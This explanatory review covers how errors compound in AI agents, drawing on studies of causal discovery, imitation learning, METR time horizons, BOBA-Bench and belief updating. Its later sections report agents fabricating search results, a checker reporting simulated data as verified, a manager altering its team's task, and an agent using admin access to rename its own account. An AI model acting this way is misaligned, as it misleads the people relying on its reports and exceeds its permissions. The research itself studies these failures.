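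Real answer sources don't make errors evenly, and this can change which order is best. Gui and Shen had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from 2024, compare 1,266 citations of 23 papers, taken from a collection called Cora. The model wrongly answered "different" for 6.6% of the 62,423 pairs that cited the same paper. Starting with the most similar pairs now worked best, leaving 5.7% of pairs wrong, compared with 8.1% for the star and 15.3% for a random order.

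The model rarely made mistakes about very similar citations. It was wrong on 2.2% of the pairs that the similarity order relied on, compared with 8.4% for the star. When Gui and Shen moved each paper's errors to random pairs, keeping the number of errors the same, the similarity order lost its advantage and produced 3.5 wrong pairs per wrong answer, compared with 1.7 for the star. With only 23 papers, the original difference between those two orders could also have been due to chance. The star's advantage over the random order was clearer.

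An agent can therefore limit the damage in two ways through the order of its questions. It can arrange them so that no single answer decides too much, or it can rely on the questions its source answers best. The second approach did at least as well in the Cora test, but it works only if the agent knows where its source is reliable.

### One wrong arrow in a causal graph

The arrows in a causal graph also constrain one another. A program that learns a graph from observation usually begins by finding which variables are directly connected. It then looks for colliders, where arrows from two unconnected variables meet at a third, as in X → Z ← Y. Colliders are recognisable in the data because X and Y are unrelated overall but become related among cases with the same value of Z.

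The program can then infer more arrows from two facts, which *Fast Causal Orientation Learning in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2022) sets out. It has already found every collider, and the arrows of a causal graph never form a loop. Christopher Meek turned these facts into four rules in 1995. Two of them show the idea:

- If *c* → *a*, *a* is connected to *b*, and *c* and *b* are unconnected, then *a* → *b*. The opposite arrow would create a new collider.
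- If *a* → *c* → *b* and *a* is connected to *b*, then *a* → *b*. The opposite arrow would close a loop.

The other two rules apply the same reasoning to groups of four variables. *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (2024) describes the rules as sound and complete, meaning they infer only correct arrows and miss none that follow from the information the program has. But this guarantee holds only if the starting arrows are correct.

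Suppose the truth about the office network is this chain:

people in the office → network traffic → router load → router temperature → dropped connections

The data show the four links and that there are no colliders. Five graphs fit, because all the arrows could lead away from any one of the five variables. The agent asks a technician whether heat causes the dropped connections or the other way round. The technician wrongly says that devices heat the router when they try to reconnect.

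The agent now has an arrow from dropped connections to temperature. Temperature and load are connected, but dropped connections and load are not, so the agent concludes from the first rule that temperature causes load. Applying the rule twice more, it concludes that load causes traffic and that traffic causes people to be in the office. One wrong answer has reversed all four arrows, and the resulting graph breaks none of the rules.

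If the agent had first asked whether people cause network traffic or traffic brings people in, the obvious answer would have settled all four arrows correctly. A chain of arrows works the same way as the spaniel questions. In a random order, the agent asks the misleading question first a quarter of the time, so the average damage is again 1. Other graphs may behave differently because the rule against loops has two premises. Gui and Shen don't analyse Meek's rules.

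A wrong arrow can't always affect the whole graph. *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2023) shows that the rules spread arrows only downstream. If router load were the true starting point of the chain, with arrows leading from it in both directions, the technician's mistake would reverse only the two arrows between dropped connections and load. The arrows from load to traffic and from traffic to people would still be correct.

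### Using unreliable experts

A program can also start from a wrong arrow without asking anyone, by inferring a collider that isn't there. To decide whether Z is a collider between X and Y, it searches for a set of other variables that, when held fixed, makes X and Y independent. If that set leaves out Z, the program marks Z as a collider. With limited data, some tests wrongly report independence, and most of the sets the program tries leave out Z, so it is more likely to infer a false collider than to miss a real one. With 20 variables besides X and Y, for example, 171 pairs leave out Z and 19 include it.

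*Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors* (Lyu, Turcan and colleagues, 2025) proposes MosaCD, which starts from a language model's knowledge instead. For each connection, MosaCD gives the model descriptions of the two variables and the relevant test results, and asks it to choose a direction. It repeats the question five times with the options in each of two orders. It keeps an arrow only if the majority answer is the same for both orders, then discards any arrow that contradicts the test results or closes a loop. It infers more arrows from those that remain, first using evidence that a variable is not a collider and only then adding new colliders.

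Lyu and colleagues tested MosaCD on 13 standard problems with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On average, 5.0% of MosaCD's starting arrows were false, compared with 27.1% for the usual method of starting from colliders. MosaCD also found about twice as many true starting arrows. They scored the final graphs with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method finds more of the true arrows and fewer false ones. MosaCD averaged 0.76, and the next-best method that used a language model averaged 0.66.

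Starting with a correct arrow can help as much as starting with a wrong one hurts. On one problem with 35 variables, giving the program one true arrow, chosen at random without a language model, raised its F1 from 0.64 to 0.86.

Asking a question twice, with the options in both orders, exposes a model that tends to pick the first option, but it doesn't expose an error the model makes both times. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can survive their filter. On the four largest problems, 11.2% of the starting arrows were false. The method also can't fully repair mistakes from the earlier step, in which the program decides which variables are connected.

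*From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) gives the expert less power and applies its guesses to that earlier step. The program begins by connecting every pair of variables, then removes a connection whenever a test finds the two variables independent. The expert guesses which connections are real, and the program tests the doubtful ones first. Removing a false connection early reduces the number of tests on neighbouring connections, which leaves fewer chances to remove a true one by mistake. A bad guess can worsen the order of the tests, but only a test can remove a connection, so with enough data the program reaches the right graph however poor the expert is.

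With limited data, F1 still fell by about 8% when the simulated expert was as bad as random guessing or worse. Guesses from Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, improved F1 by 15% on a set of 100 measurements of 11 proteins. Correctly removing a connection helps to preserve true connections later on, but it can also make a false one harder to remove. For this reason, Hiremath and colleagues could prove an overall benefit only after redesigning the standard procedure to test each connection fully before moving on to the next.

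A program can also leave an arrow undecided until it knows more. The program in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (Huang and Zhou, 2025) ranks the undirected connections and starts with the one whose direction it should be able to infer most reliably from the data. If both directions fit about equally well, it postpones the decision. On a graph with four undirected connections, the ranking put the right one first in 95% of simulated data sets for one type of relationship but 38% for another. Even so, Huang and Zhou report that early mistakes had little effect on later arrows, partly because the program often left a badly chosen connection undirected.

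### Causal depth

When an agent uses a causal graph to predict quantities, an error can shrink or grow at each link. If a rise of 1 degree in router temperature adds half a dropped connection per hour, an error of 4 degrees becomes an error of 2 dropped connections per hour. After three links that each halve the error, an eighth of it remains. Errors that travel along different paths can add up or cancel out.

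*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) analyzes errors that pass through a system repeatedly. In the simplest case, a single feedback loop multiplies an error by a fixed factor on each pass. With a factor of 0.8, the accumulated error levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 times the original. With a factor of 1 or more, it grows without limit. The damage therefore depends on the strength of the links as well as their number.

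The simulation gives only weak evidence that depth itself makes errors worse. It compared a model that had learned to predict by watching with one that knew the true causal graph, and varied the depth of the graph from 1 to 8. The gap between the two models' average squared errors was 3.39 at depth 1, 4.12 at depth 4, 3.31 at depth 6 and 4.24 at depth 8. The rank correlation between depth and the gap was 0.54, which could easily be due to chance with only six depths tested. Most of the gap was already there at depth 1, so in this test the mistaken causal model mattered far more than the number of links its errors passed through.

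## Whether errors multiply as a task gets longer

Each extra step in a task gives an agent another chance to go wrong. A common argument concludes that agents are bound to fail at long tasks, even if they rarely make a mistake at any single step. It has four premises:

1. The agent makes a mistake at each step with the same probability, *p*.
2. Mistakes are independent, so one doesn't make another more or less likely.
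3. The task succeeds only if every step is right.
4. Nobody repairs a mistake.

For a task of *n* steps, it follows that

chance of success = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs none of them, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and a less than 1% chance of completing 500. If it catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%.

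The same formula can support optimism. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make assumptions similar to those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun and calculate the task length at which an agent's chance of success falls to one half. That length is ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 0.69 ÷ *p*, where *p* is the chance of an error at each step. It is 69 steps for an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step, and 138 for one that is right 99.5% of the time. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test therefore doubles the length of task the agent can complete half the time.

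It is not always clear what to use for *n* and *p*. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, because an agent that retries one action 50 times hasn't done a long task. They also describe robots that reliably move one block but fail completely at tasks with three moves in a row. Compounding can't explain this failure, because at 95% per move, three moves would still succeed 86% of the time. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, planning mistakes and forgotten instructions came to dominate as tasks grew longer. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones, which bring new kinds of mistakes.

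The third premise is often too strict, since many errors never affect the result. The second and fourth premises have received more study.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert, shows how one mistake can make another more likely. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver, then drifts to the edge of the road. The good driver never did that, so the recordings don't show how to steer back, and the program is likely to make another mistake.

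Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let ε be the program's error rate in the situations an expert would get into, and let the task have *T* steps. The chance that the program has left familiar territory by step *t* is at most about *t* × ε. In the worst case, it gets every later step wrong too. Adding up the expected number of wrong steps gives

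ε + 2ε + 3ε + … + *T*ε ≈ ε*T*² ÷ 2

Ross and Bagnell's bound is ε*T*². It is twice as large because ε is an average over the whole task, and the program's mistakes could all come near the start, where they do the most damage.

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a program that never recovers from a mistake would average about five wrong steps in a 100-step task. A program that recovers at once from every mistake would average 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the first average to about 20 and the second to 0.2. The averages of five and 20 are worst cases, and a program that sometimes recovers will do better.

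In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program first learns from the expert's recordings and then drives by itself. The expert marks the right action for each situation the program got into. The program learns again from the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds, the examples include situations that the program's own errors lead to, such as being at the edge of the road.

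With DAgger, the bound grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*², provided that an expert could recover from any single mistake with limited further loss. If a mistake can't be undone, as when a car goes over a cliff, examples of good steering won't help, and the growth can become quadratic again. The method also needs an expert willing to label many situations that a competent driver would never get into.

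The quadratic bound applies to the number of wrong steps, while (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance of completing a task without any. Mistakes that follow from the first don't lower that chance, because the formula already counts the task as failed. They still matter when partial success has value or when someone has to repair the damage.

### When a model's own errors are in view

Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language models. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

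The models also became less accurate as the runs went on. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't by itself make later turns count as wrong. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with an artificial one and controlled how many of its answers were wrong.

Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text may continue a record full of errors by making more of them.

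Larger model size reduced the effect of task length on accuracy, but not the effect of earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was correct, but became less accurate as it contained more mistakes. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, while removing earlier turns from the context reduced it.

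Qwen3's thinking models, which reason at length before answering, behaved differently. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern. They also worked out each new turn without referring back to their earlier answers. The test covered only one family of thinking models, so earlier errors may still reduce the accuracy of others.

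Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of numbers each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one unrepaired mistake in 10,000 steps. The large models that answered without written reasoning managed no more than six numbers.

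### What time horizons imply about the error rate

Adding numbers is an artificial task, and real work gives an agent more ways to fail and more chances to recover. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures performance on longer tasks, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled human, and an agent's time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

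In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

This is strong evidence against a fixed, high error rate. Under the formula, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. At that rate, it would complete a 27-hour task about once in 134 million attempts. An agent that completes half of such tasks has about a 2.5% chance of a fatal mistake per hour.

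That 2.5% covers only unrepaired mistakes. We can't tell from the success rate whether newer agents make fewer mistakes or fix more of them, but repair is clearly part of the work. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent that could never recover from a wrong first attempt would make no progress on such a task.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even an error that large would leave most of a 27-fold increase.

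Other details of METR's data conflict with the idea that every hour carries the same risk. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 of 50% success on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes. If the error rate were constant, the 50% figure would imply 80% success at 44 minutes. GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and its success fell more slowly as tasks got longer.

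One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Of the tasks that take a human 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed in all six of METR's usual runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. Many of its failures were therefore persistent errors, which running the same agent again would not fix.

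Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that difficulty doesn't rise steadily with length. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take a human 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Under the formula, an agent that succeeds at 99% of two-minute tasks should succeed at only 86% of half-hour ones. Beyond half an hour, difficulty did rise with length.

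METR's time horizons are based on tasks whose results a program can check, and an agent can often run the same kind of check while it works. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

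### Twenty requests in a row

A time horizon measures one task at a time, each starting without earlier errors. In practice, people often give an agent a series of requests that build on its earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested what happens when nobody checks that work.

Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent that completes a chain rebuilds changes the project's developers once made. A language model wrote each request from tests the developers had added, and the agent never sees those tests.

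The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting with the code it left after the previous request. When it submits its work, a separate program runs the hidden tests for this request and the earlier ones. The agent doesn't learn the result, and the next request arrives whether or not the tests passed. The agent has no record of its earlier mistakes in the new conversation, but they remain in the code.

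Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models, with eight attempts at every chain. The average results depend heavily on what counts as success:

| What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|
| A single request, taken on its own | 95% |
| A chain in which every request passed and nothing later broke | 39% |
| A chain whose final code passes every test | 51% |
| The same, with one outside message and one repair round after each failed request | 59% |

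For 20 requests at 95% each, the formula gives 0.95²⁰ = 36%. The comparable figure is 39%, which also counts only chains in which every step was right. The 51% includes chains in which the agent made a mistake and repaired it by the end, so comparing the formula with that figure would make mistakes seem to compound less than they did.

The formula predicts the share of flawless chains well. Cuadron and Gupta put the failure rate at 3% to 6% per request, with no decline as a chain progresses. At those rates, the formula predicts that 54% and 29% of 20-request chains would be flawless. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 55.8% of chains without a mistake, and the worst, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 27.5%.

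After the first mistake, however, the assumption that errors are independent clearly fails. When no earlier request was still failing, the ten models succeeded at the next one 90.7% to 96.5% of the time. When three or more were still failing, they succeeded 61.1% to 82.9% of the time. The models completed 95% of requests taken singly, but only 66% to 84% of requests over whole chains.

This decline is partly because difficult requests tend to come together. To account for this, Cuadron and Gupta gave the models the same requests on the developers' own code. The failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower, so the broken code caused much of the decline. On their own, agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of failing tests.

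Mistakes that nobody had noticed hurt later work, rather than AI-written code in itself. When earlier requests had all passed their tests, models did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers', within one percentage point on average. The most common of these mistakes, for all models but one, was breaking something that the request hadn't asked the agent to touch.

Some chains were also much harder than others. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 16% of the chains, and no model completed any of another 16%. If the models had failed independently, Cuadron and Gupta would have expected fewer than one chain in each group. Using several agents therefore gives less protection than you would expect from their separate success rates.

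The requests in a chain depend on each other less than its length suggests. About 73% of requests after the first use something that an earlier request introduced, but only 29% use something from the one immediately before. The longest sequence of such dependencies in a typical chain is six. Many of the projects also start small, with a median of about 420 lines of code. An early mistake might do more damage in a series where each request depended directly on the one before.

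### What an outside check recovers

The agents in BOBA-Bench could write and run their own tests, and they usually submitted their work once those tests passed. The tests barely lowered the chance of a hidden mistake. If an agent has misunderstood a request, its tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding.

Asking a model to review the finished code helped little. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models on pairs of implementations, one right and one wrong, that the same author had written for the same request. The models judged each implementation separately, and could run the code and write tests. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

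Seven of the models, including all four from Anthropic, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three from OpenAI were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of other models'.

Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, would produce mostly false alarms if mistakes were rare. It rejected 23% of wrong implementations and 8% of correct ones. At those rates, if five submissions in 100 were wrong, it would reject about one of them and seven or eight of the correct ones.

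A reliable outside signal was more useful, even when it carried almost no information. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59% on average. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten models, and for three of them it was too small to rule out chance. Starting again from the same code without the message did not help, so the gain came from learning that something was wrong.

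When a repair succeeded, the next request failed no more often than it would have on code that had always been correct. This is the study's strongest evidence that checking early stops a mistake from spreading. But even with the message, models fixed only 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without it. The repair rounds also caused new damage, adding 3 to 9 percentage points to the share of chains in which working code later broke.

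Telling an agent what is wrong works better than repeatedly telling it only that something is wrong. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of the less specific message. After eight rounds of that message, more than 40% of the failed requests were still unrepaired.

The hidden tests checked the agents' work far more accurately than most users could. To measure the effect of false alarms, Cuadron and Gupta also rejected some correct submissions at random. After about 98% of these needless repair rounds, the work still passed its tests. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half removed most of the benefit of checking.

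## Beliefs that stop following the evidence

The agents in BOBA-Bench kept building on broken code because nobody told them it was broken. In many other failures, the agent receives a result that contradicts one of its beliefs but keeps the belief anyway.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports that agents analysing scientific data often gave the original answer even after researchers changed the data. Claude agents averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy but only 41% on "evidence-grounded accuracy", which is meant to show whether an agent used the data. The agents responded more to reversed evidence when the names of the genes were hidden, so they had probably been relying on what they already knew about those genes.

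Keeping a belief isn't always a mistake, because Bayes' rule tells an agent to change its beliefs less after an unreliable answer than after a reliable one. Agents can also change their beliefs too much. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models searching for good biochemical candidates overreacted to new data. Updates can also get worse over a long interaction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that the correlation between models' changes of belief and the changes that Bayes' rule prescribes fell as games went on.

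### The belief trap

Zou and colleagues propose a theory of how bad updates can stop an agent from making progress at all. They measure how far the agent is from the truth by

distance = −log(probability the agent gives to the truth)

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth, 1 bit when it gives the truth a probability of one half, and about 10 bits when it gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand. Only someone who knows the truth can calculate this distance.

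Now suppose the agent asks a question and gets an answer. A perfect reasoner starting from the same belief would update by Bayes' rule, while the language model updates in its own way. The update error is how much further from the truth the model ends up, on average. The progress that one question brings is therefore

expected progress = expected gain from a correct update − update error

A correct update can improve a belief by only a limited amount. In the tiger problem, where the agent hears correctly 85% of the time, hearing one sound moves a perfect reasoner at most 1.75 bits closer to the truth on average, even if it started almost certain of the wrong door. A similar limit applies whenever no answer is ever impossible.

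Zou and colleagues assume that the update error has no such ceiling. Beyond some distance from the truth, it grows at least in proportion:

update error ≥ *m* × distance − *c*

Here *m* is a positive number and *c* is a constant. If this is true, at some distance the error must cancel out everything the model could learn from an answer. Suppose a model far from the truth makes an update error equal to one fifth of its distance from it. In the tiger problem, the error reaches 1.75 bits at a distance of 8.75 bits, where the model gives the correct door a chance of about one in 430. Beyond that point, listening again isn't expected to help. A perfect reasoner starting there would return to roughly even odds after about five more sounds.

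Zou and colleagues call such a region a belief trap and say that the agent never leaves it. But their proof covers only the average effect of each question, so a lucky series of answers could still get the agent out.

They also conclude that an agent with bad updates will inevitably enter a trap. This conclusion needs much stronger assumptions, including that even the perfect reasoner remains very unsure until the agent enters the trap. When *m* is one fifth, the perfect reasoner must give the truth a probability below one in 400 million throughout that time. Few ordinary problems are that hard, so the theory is more useful for explaining how a trap could arise than for showing that traps are common.

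### How well the assumption is supported

The theory depends on update errors growing with distance, which Zou and colleagues tested on only one of their five tasks. In that task, a model learns a user's taste in films by asking which of two films the user prefers. On every turn, it writes down its estimate of how much the user cares about each attribute of a film.

Nobody can read the model's full belief state, so Zou and colleagues approximated the distance with the squared difference between the estimated and true preferences, and the correct update with a standard statistical formula. They collected more than 150,000 updates from Qwen-2.5 models and fitted a line to the smallest errors at each distance. The slopes for the two models they plotted were 0.10 and 0.47, so larger distances went with larger errors.

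This is limited support. Zou and colleagues chose by hand the distance at which each line starts. They also fitted the lines to the tenth percentile of the errors, so roughly a tenth of the updates had smaller errors than the supposed minimum. For the model with the flatter line, the line starts at a distance of 10, but the minimum stays below zero until about 31, so between those distances the line doesn't show that the model's updates were any worse than the formula's.

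### Why training can punish a good question

A trap can also do harm during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a training program makes the actions it credits with success more likely. In these tasks the reward comes only at the end, so the program has to divide the credit among many earlier actions. One common method keeps a running estimate of the chance of success and credits each action according to what happens afterwards.

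Suppose a good question raises that estimate from 0.3 to 0.5. The agent then falls into a trap, asks ten useless questions and fails. If the program gives later events full weight, the question's credit is the final result minus the estimate before the question, or 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Training then makes the agent less likely to ask the question, although it helped. If the program had counted only what happened before the trap, the credit would have been 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2.

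Zou and colleagues state a condition under which the average credit for early questions turns negative, but that condition can never be met. It requires the estimated chance of success to fall, after the agent enters the trap, by more than the number of turns between the question and the trap. That number is at least one, and a probability can't fall by more than one.

The weaker claim, that useless turns lower the credit for earlier ones, doesn't need this condition, and experiments confirmed it. In failed runs, early actions received more credit when the program removed the useless turns from the end of the run. Raising the limit on a run from 6 turns to 15 lowered the credit for early actions further.

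### Cutting training runs short

The remedy, called T³, ends a training run once the agent has stopped making progress. In principle, this is when the set of possible answers has not shrunk by some minimum amount for several turns, but in practice each task needs its own sign that progress has stalled.

Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, using three standard algorithms called PPO, GRPO and GSPO. The table gives scores out of 100 without and with T³:

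| Task | When the program ends the run | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a hidden number | A guess contradicts earlier feedback | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Identify hidden logic circuits | No candidate ruled out for three turns | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Explain a puzzling story | Five replies of "unknown" in a row | 28.8 → 36.9 | 36.5 → 39.5 | 36.6 → 37.0 |
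| Estimate a user's taste in films | Estimate moves away from the truth twice in a row | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
| Recommend a film the agent hasn't seen | Same as above | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

Zou and colleagues summarise the gains as up to 30 points, although the largest gain in their results is 41 points, on the film recommendation task with GSPO. Shorter runs also made training more efficient. On the circuits task with PPO, the model reached the same reward with 34% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

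The film recommendation results fit the theory well. Before any training, the model picked the right film 27.7% of the time. Training with each of the three algorithms lowered that accuracy without T³ and raised it with T³. The drop without T³ is what might happen if the algorithms were penalizing good questions.

Part of the benefit came from shorter runs. When the program ended circuit runs at random, with a 10% chance at each turn, the PPO score rose from 61.7 to 69.0, nearly half the gain from detecting stalls. With a 50% chance it fell to 13.2, because most runs ended before the agent had learned enough. In the task of estimating a user's taste, random cuts added at most 2.7 points, compared with 7 for T³. A useful signal therefore has to identify stalls, and cutting a run too early removes good questions along with useless ones.

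The signal for the two film tasks also requires knowing the user's true preferences. Zou and colleagues tried an alternative that doesn't, which was to end a run when the agent's estimate had almost stopped changing. Depending on the threshold, this scored between 44.3 and 50.7 in the taste task, compared with 49.0 for the original signal. Its weakness is that an agent that has found the right answer will also stop changing its estimate.

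T³ acts only during training. It may make a model less likely to fall into a trap, but it doesn't help an agent that falls into one while working for a user. The user could use the same signals to decide when to stop the run, but the signals wouldn't show which of the agent's beliefs is false.

### Belief inertia

Knowing what an agent believed just before and just after it saw something helps explain why it ignored what it saw. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these beliefs in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. In one example, an agent sees a knife on a countertop and then decides that it still needs to find a knife. Ignoring observations in this way was the main kind of failure in the unsuccessful runs they examined.

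To read a belief, they paused the run and added a yes-or-no question, such as whether a key was in a box. They compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply. A model may lean towards one answer whatever has happened, so they also asked the question without the history of the run and subtracted the result:

belief value = (yes score − no score, with the history) − (yes score − no score, without it)

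They reversed the sign when the true answer was "no", so a positive value always means a correct belief.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to 100 cases in which an agent had neglected an observation. Before the agent acted, its belief value was close to zero. After it acted, but before it saw the result, it strongly held a false belief about what the action had done. Seeing the result made the belief slightly less wrong, but the value stayed negative, a pattern they call belief inertia.

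When the agents' input also included a description of the simulation's true state, the belief value became positive and the agents succeeded much more often. Evidently, they could choose sensible actions once they had the right belief. But the description may also have helped simply by repeating the important fact or adding facts missing from the observation.

A model's answer to an added question may differ from the belief that guides its next action, although Wang and colleagues found the two were correlated. They also selected the 100 cases because the agents had ignored an observation, so the results help explain those failures but don't show how often agents update correctly.

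### Making the agent compare prediction with result

Wang and colleagues propose a procedure called Estimate-Verify-Update for live runs. After each action, the agent writes down what it expected to happen, compares this with what it observed, and then writes a new summary of the situation. It chooses its next action from that summary instead of the full history. In the knife example, the agent would have to write that it had expected no knife, that there is one on the countertop, and that it no longer needs to search.

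The tests used ALFWorld and two other simulated environments. Adding the procedure to the instructions of DeepSeek V3.2, a model from 2025, raised its success rates by 3.3 percentage points on average. Training two small Qwen models to use the procedure raised theirs by 10.4 points on average. The largest gain was on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, where the success rate of a small model that had learned by copying examples rose from 13.7% to 45.3%.

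Extra thinking alone doesn't explain the improvement. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded 47.6% of the time with a standard method and 49.8% with the new procedure. When Wang and colleagues told the model to reflect several times, it used more reasoning tokens than with the new procedure but succeeded only 46.3% of the time. General reflection doesn't give the agent a specific prediction to compare with the result.

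However, the prediction isn't fully independent of the new observation. In the equations that define the method, the model's input already includes that observation when the model generates the prediction, so it could adjust the prediction to fit.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) applies a similar idea to research agents. An agent with only a planning procedure went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, and then to further hypotheses or tests, without ever stating how the evidence had changed its beliefs. The proposed protocol requires the agent to link every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. Agents using it came to accept some hypotheses they had initially doubted and reject some they had favoured.

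Both methods help only if the new evidence is sound. Wang and colleagues warn that belief updates may become unstable when observations are sparse, noisy or ambiguous. An agent that always believes its latest observation would avoid inertia but also accept every false reading.

### The agent that renamed itself

Simulated households are simple, and the important observation is usually a single sentence. Wang and colleagues at Villanova University looked for ignored evidence in records of longer tasks. Their main example is the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner".

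The agent had to ask Alex where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. It had logged into the chat system as an administrator, and instead of searching the staff directory for Alex, it opened the user administration page and renamed itself.

After sending its question to the wrong colleague, the agent believed that it had asked Alex and only had to wait. Two observations in the record were evidence against this, but the agent never acted on them. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code copied.

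Waiting is reasonable after sending a question, so each of the 81 turns the agent spent waiting looks sensible if its belief is true. Nothing in the task made the agent check the belief. Making the agent forget its false belief would have let it try again, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

### Evidence in 95 failed runs

That run comes from a separate collection. For their main study, Wang and colleagues examined 95 other failed runs by six systems in which several agents work together, most of them answering questions that require web searches or calculations. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run in full and record on a form the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure, any later evidence against that mistake, and what the agents did about it.

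In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Of all 95 mistakes, 42% were wrong decisions made with enough information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting the result of a search the agent had never made, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or altered version of the task, so the team worked on the wrong question.

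In 68 of the 95 runs, or 72%, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. The agents used this evidence as follows:

| What happened to the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent received it and never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent mentioned it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| No agent saw it | 1 |

The first two rows make up 88% of the runs that contained such evidence. In one of these runs, an agent responsible for checking noticed that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

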